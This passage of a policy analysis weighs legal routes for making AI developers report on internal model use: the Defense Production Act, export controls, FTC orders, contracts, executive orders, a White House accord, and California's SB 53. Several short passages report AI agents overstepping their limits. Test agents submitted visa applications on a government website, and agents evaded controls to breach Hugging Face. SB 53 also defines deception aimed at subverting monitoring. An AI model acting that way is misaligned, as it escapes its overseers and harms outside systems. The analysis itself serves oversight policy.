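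Deleting these few words would affect AI reporting more than the larger fines would. Under the stricter wording, BIS could easily defend its questions about developers and clusters, but it would have more trouble showing that every red-team result was essential. A court would also have less reason to defer to the President, because the words that expressly give him discretion would be gone. The Congressional Research Service's account of the amended bill's changes to the information power mentions the fines and the personal data limit but not these deletions, so the committee may have decided to keep the words. Anyone planning a new reporting rule should check the final wording before relying on the legal case for the old one.

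The text as introduced would have sent all lawsuits over actions under the Act straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. A company challenging a reporting rule could have skipped the trial court, and BIS would have had to defend the rule in only one place.

The bill had no Senate companion in August 2026. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, but both parties supported the bill in committee, so the change of majority need not hurt its chances. Until Congress passes this bill or another long renewal, any quarterly duty based on section 705 could lapse every few months.

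## Choosing a legal vehicle now

Suppose that in early December 2026 an official wants large AI developers to report every three months on the models they train, test and use internally. Biden's order is gone, but several other laws and agreements could carry the duty, and some of them did not exist in 2024. Six tests help to compare them:

1. Can the government compel a company to report?
2. Does the duty reach unreleased models and the company's own use of them?
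3. How soon could the first reports arrive?
4. Who can end the duty?
5. Does the law protect companies' secrets?
6. What happens to a company that refuses?

### Another survey under the Defense Production Act

BIS still holds its delegated power under section 705, so the Secretary of Commerce could have BIS survey AI developers again without a new executive order. An order from the President would add political weight and could remove the doubt about subpoenas.

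The survey could ask about unreleased models, automated research and what internal agents can change, none of which BIS expressly listed in 2024. BIS issued the first survey 88 days after Biden's order. At that pace, a survey begun on 3 December 2026 would go out on 1 March 2027, and answers could arrive about a month later. A standing quarterly reporting duty would take longer because BIS would have to propose a rule and consider comments.

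Section 705 expires after 11 December unless Congress extends it, so BIS should prepare the questions now and set a deadline for answers that falls within the next extension. The legal doubts about section 705 mostly concern red-team results, which BIS could leave for later.

President Trump is willing to use the Act in general, for example to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. It is less clear whether AI companies would now trust the government with reports made under the Act.

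### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline and threatened to either invoke the Defense Production Act to get the model on his terms or label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that his company was a danger to it.

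Hegseth applied the label, and Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. The company filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

To force a supplier to accept an order, Hegseth would have needed title I of the Act, which covers priority contracts, rather than section 705. It is doubtful that title I lets the government redesign a product as well as buy it ahead of other customers. The two powers are still connected, because BIS justified its reports in 2024 partly by the need to know which companies had models that the defense industry could use. A developer that reports a very capable unreleased model might reasonably fear that the Pentagon will then demand the model. The Act's confidentiality provision probably allows BIS to share the developer's answers with the Pentagon for defense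 work.

The dispute probably made the Act less attractive as a reporting tool to developers, including those that had accepted reporting in principle in 2024. It also weakened one Republican objection, because a Republican administration had claimed that the Act could reach AI models. Grabow complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under presidents of both parties, and his criticism applies to both uses of the Act.

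BIS could reduce the fear by promising in writing that no one will use the answers to support a title I order. Congress could do more by passing H.R. 7688, the pending bill to renew the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the President issue priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That condition would not apply to section 705, so the government could still ask questions in ordinary times but would have less power to commandeer what it learned about.

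### Export controls and emergency powers

Commerce can act much faster through export controls. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, which Bloomberg obtained. The requirement covered foreigners "wherever located", so Anthropic would have needed a license even for a foreign engineer in its own San Francisco office. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

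AI developers employ many foreign nationals, and Commerce could use this power to require quarterly reports on how a company uses the model as a condition of the licenses covering those employees. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no sunset clause, also lets Commerce demand records from those it regulates, keeps license information confidential and provides for up to 20 years in prison for willful violations.

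But Commerce can control only exports and foreigners' access. A company could avoid the condition by letting only citizens and permanent residents use the model. Using a license to get information is also far more disruptive than asking for it. Anthropic responded to Lutnick's letter by disabling both models for every customer. It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that such decisions needed a clear, rules-based process.

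The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Biden used for the foreign cloud rules, is a worse choice because an American company's research on its own machines may involve no foreign interest.

### Conditions in federal contracts

An agency that buys an AI model can write reporting duties into the contract. It could ask for quarterly information on incidents and internal use, including for models the government isn't buying, if the supplier agreed. A supplier that knowingly certified a false report to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. That liability is a better deterrent than the DPA's $10,000 fine, at least on a large contract.

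The government may soon have more contracts to use. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But officials who need a model quickly will not want to risk losing it in a dispute over reporting terms.

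Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the main weakness of requiring reports through federal contracts. A company that earns most of its revenue from other customers can refuse the terms, and the government can cut off a developer whose reports it wants. After Trump's order to cut ties with Anthropic, officials would have learned nothing about the company from a contract clause. Contract reporting therefore works best as a supplement, for details that matter to a military buyer.

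### Federal Trade Commission orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can require companies to file "annual or special" reports or answer specific questions under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It can do this without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024, the day before BIS issued its own survey, the FTC announced orders of this kind to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships in AI. FTC staff published a report on the answers a year later.

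The FTC has collected data quarterly before. From the 1940s until 1982, it ran the Quarterly Financial Report, a compulsory survey of manufacturers that the Census Bureau then took over. Section 6(b) is also permanent, so the FTC's authority to collect information would not lapse if Congress missed a deadline.

Some of the subject matter fits the FTC poorly. The FTC could ask whether a company's claims about the safety of its models match its internal test results, or whether automated research is giving a few firms a lasting advantage over competitors. But questions about the theft of model weights are easier to connect to defense than to consumers. The FTC must not publish trade secrets, but it can share them with other law enforcement agencies. Developers would also be wary of answering candidly, since the agency might sue them.

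A company that ignores an order faces a penalty of roughly $700 a day, enough to rent a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips for about 13 seconds at $2 per chip-hour. A court order is the main threat, as it is under the DPA.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Investigators usually use civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, to seek evidence of particular violations. The investigation may produce many documents about internal development, but it will end when the FTC closes the case, and it does not give other parts of the government regular information about the industry.

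### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that deals with some of the same models as Biden's but relies on cooperation. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can ask the government to assess models still under development, and can then give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

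Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's article, suggests that joining the voluntary framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks reputational damage and closer scrutiny from national security officials. Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, which lends that argument some support. But informal pressure is less predictable than a legal duty, and a company under pressure can still choose what to share.

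Officials would learn little from the order about how developers use their models internally. The 30-day period leads up to a planned release, so it never begins for a model that stays inside the company. The tests measure a model's cybersecurity capabilities, so officials would not learn from them how many of the developer's own experiments the model runs or what it has done without permission.

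Trump required the framework within 60 days. A White House official confirmed that the administration had finished it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers complained about the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Secrecy makes some sense for the classified tests, but much less for the terms on which companies take part.

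Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Commerce could still require reporting through a DPA survey, because a reporting requirement does not make developers seek permission, and the provision limits only what officials may do under the order itself.

Companies have separate agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in these agreements, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. Officials can learn more about a model from such tests than from a written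 report by its maker. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements left out some frontier developers, and that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, makes clear. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

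- internal controls on models during training and deployment, including controls against hacking and unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator, whom the company chooses;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord covers internal development better than Trump's June order does, because its monitoring begins during training and does not depend on release. But the reports go to the company's own directors, and the accord does not require the company to send them to the government.

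At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to set up the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Each company may therefore have auditors' findings on its controls by February. BIS could ask for copies in a DPA survey, which would add very little work for the companies.

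Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord may still affect their companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter observes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct even for companies that have not made them. A lawyer suing a non-signatory after an accident could ask why it had no outside auditor.

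Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), notes that the force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Counting from 4 October, the deadline is 1 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force has already told AI laboratories to report incidents.

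Jay Clayton, who heads the group and is also director of national intelligence, is considering making such reports mandatory. As an example of the problem, he cited AI agents Anthropic was testing that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). The applications seem to have done little harm, but a developer that loses track of its agents on a government website could lose track of them somewhere more important. Clayton would need a new statute or an existing power, such as section 705, to require the reports.

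### A federal statute

Congress could write a law that meets all six tests. The law could explicitly cover internal use, set penalties large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue, create a secure office to receive the reports, and make the reporting duty permanent. Existing proposals do only part of this.

The most demanding bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at the Energy Department, require developers of the largest models to hand over information such as code, training data and weights on request, and forbid them to deploy a model unless they complied. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The department could learn about unreleased models this way, but the bill focuses on testing what a system can do and does not require quarterly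 reports on how a company uses it.

The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) would require companies to evaluate certain systems before deployment, mainly because of concerns about discrimination. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would provide for transparency, assessment frameworks and security testing of frontier models. The draft comes closer to what BIS wanted, but it has no legal force, and its sponsors may change it before introducing it as a bill.

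Congress is unlikely to finish any of these in December. According to Legal 500, it also has to deal with government funding, the defense authorization bill, the Farm Bill, surface transportation and several health programs. By late October, the House had passed only three of the year's twelve spending bills. Sponsors will probably have to start again in the new Congress in January. Even if Congress passes a law by the summer of 2027, an agency may need about a year to write regulations, so the first reports might not arrive until 2028.

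Lawmakers must also decide which systems the law covers. Trump told his science adviser to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" by late November 2026. Arnold & Porter point out that only Congress can adopt it, and that a broader or narrower definition could change the reach of existing laws that refer to artificial intelligence. A reporting statute would do better to set its own threshold than to rely on the term "super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence."

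### California's SB 53

California already requires regular reports on internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use of its frontier models". The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing.

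SB 53 uses the same figure as BIS, 10^26 operations, but defines it better. It counts the computing power used in both the original training run and the developer's later refinements, so a company can't avoid the threshold by calling reinforcement learning a separate run. It also covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so a small firm that refines someone else's large model is not covered.

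| Item | BIS proposal of 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports regularly | Anyone in the US group with a large enough run or new cluster | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates |
| Planned training runs | Yes, six months ahead | No |
| Computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Model weights | Ownership, possession and protection | A published framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights |
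| Safety tests | Results of relevant red-team tests | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Internal use of finished models | Only if BIS asked | Yes |
| Schedule | Four fixed dates a year | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the company chooses |
| Follow-up questions | Yes, with 30 days to answer | No equivalent procedure |
| Incidents | No separate deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
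| Information for the public | None | Safety framework; a report when a new model is released |
| Penalty | Fine of $10,000 (probably more for a company), up to a year in prison | Up to $1 million per violation |

BIS would have learned how many large training runs were planned and where the hardware was. California learns neither under SB 53, but the law still applies after training ends. A company that was only using a finished model would have to keep sending summaries to California if its revenue was high enough, while it might have sent BIS only statements of no activity.

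The company largely decides how much those summaries reveal. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer could conclude that its internal agents pose no such risk and send half a page explaining why. It need not state what share of its research AI carries out, how much computing power the agents use or which systems they can change. But the company must follow its published framework, which has to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. It therefore cannot avoid the duty by never assessing anything.

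The incident rule has similar limits. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 20 visa applications would almost certainly not qualify. Whether the July breach of Hugging Face did is arguable, since OpenAI's agents evaded the company's controls during a test of hacking, not deception. If the breach counted, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days of discovering it. Counting from 20 July, when the company connected its agents with the breach, the report was due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had told the public.

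California protects the reports fairly well. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report that combines incidents anonymously. The state may share incident reports with the federal government. It may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter, so companies would not have to report the same event twice.

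### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident, which makes it the better source of early warning. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee companies, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. California's law is the more established source of information on internal use. Illinois' SB 315 is also worth checking, particularly for how it treats internal use and whether a company can reuse a report written for California.

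### Federal moves against state AI laws

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot override state laws by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do so. It is doubtful that the FCC, a telecommunications regulator, has such power over AI developers.

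The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June. That case concerns how AI systems treat people, so a victory for xAI would not necessarily affect confidential risk reports in California. The greater danger to SB 53 is a bipartisan draft, also described by Pillsbury, that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. If such an override covered SB 53 and took effect before the federal agency had written its reporting rules, nobody would receive regular reports on internal use in the meantime. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping the state duties in force until the first federal reports were due.

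### The routes compared

| Route | Can it compel? | Unreleased models and internal use | First reports | Who can end it | Protection of secrets | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA survey or rule | Yes | Yes, if BIS asks | Spring 2027 for a survey, if Congress renews the Act | President, BIS, Congress, courts | Strong; leaks are a crime | Fine, possible prison, court order |
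| Export controls | Yes, over exports and foreigners' access | Partly | Weeks | President, Commerce, Congress, courts | Strong | Heavy fines, prison, loss of foreign users |
| Emergency powers | Yes, where there is a foreign interest | Very little | Months | President, Congress, courts | Moderate | Heavy fines, prison |
| Federal contracts | Only if the supplier agrees | Yes, if the contract covers them | Contract by contract | Either party, within its terms | Depends on the contract | Loss of sales |
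| FTC orders | Yes | Yes, if tied to competition or consumers | Months | FTC, Congress, courts | Good, but other enforcers may see them | About $700 a day, court order |
| Order 14409 and CAISI | No | Unreleased models, but little on internal use | Testing already under way | President; each company for itself | Framework terms unpublished | Informal pressure |
| White House accord | No | Yes, but reports stay in the company | Early 2027, to its board | Each company for itself | The company keeps the reports | Informal pressure |
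| Federal statute | Yes | Depends on the text | Perhaps 2028 | Congress, courts | Depends on the text | Depends on the text |
| SB 53 | Yes | Internal use, in summary | Since 2026 | California, Congress, courts | Good | Up to $1 million per violation |

### The case for using the DPA now

Supporters of this course can point to the speed of change. Anthropic's measurements suggest that the share of its research done by Claude rose steeply between February and August. If that trend continues, a statute whose first reports arrive in 2028 would miss the period in which companies hand over much of their research to AI. A survey in the spring could record that shift, and would include Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed the accord.

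The survey should be narrow. BIS could ask about automated research, computing power, agents' access, unreleased models and the auditors' findings under the accord, the topics on which state and voluntary schemes provide the least information. It could leave out the red-team questions that are hardest to connect to defense production. BIS could commit in advance to writing an industry study from the answers, using them for nothing else, and ending the survey once Congress creates a replacement.

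The most serious objection is that the administration has threatened to use the Act to take control of Anthropic's model, so it will have trouble persuading developers that it only wants information. A written limit on use would help, though a later official could withdraw it. BIS must also show that no other responsible agency already holds adequate data, and a company might answer that California does. BIS should win that argument, because the companies largely choose the content and schedule of the summaries California receives.

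### The case for waiting for a statute

The history of the 2023 order supports those who would rather wait. One president created the reporting duty by executive order and another ended it the same way, and section 705 has needed repeated short extensions since. If BIS stretched the Act to cover prompt incident reports and lost in court, the ruling might also narrow the bureau's power to conduct ordinary surveys of shipyards and munitions plants. A statute would avoid these problems and could treat every developer alike.

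Anthropic gave an unusually good argument for this position when it complied with Lutnick's letter. According to MeriTalk, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute set out a fair and open procedure based on technical evidence. A leading developer that would accept this power under a statute should hardly object to reports.

However, Congress has not passed such a law in the more than three years since Biden's order, and it may demand an end to state reporting in exchange. Waiting for Congress makes most sense for the parts of the program that need a statute anyway, such as a one-week incident deadline. The possibility of a new law is a weak reason to postpone a survey that existing law already allows, and lawmakers would write better definitions if they had the survey responses.

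### The case for relying on voluntary and state measures

Opponents of a new federal duty can argue that much of the information already exists. California receives summaries of internal risks, CAISI tests unreleased models directly, and outside auditors should start work within weeks. Companies also tend to be more candid with testers they have invited than with an agency that can prosecute them. A second set of questionnaires would take time from the few people in each company who understand its safety tests, as the software industry's association feared in 2024.

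This argument is strongest on dangerous capabilities, where a government tester with access to the model does not have to rely on the developer's account. It is much weaker on internal use. The accord's reports go to company boards, CAISI's agreements depend on consent, and California has no procedure for asking follow-up questions when a summary is vague. To find out how fast AI research is being automated, federal officials would have to rely on a company choosing to tell California and on California being free to pass the information on.
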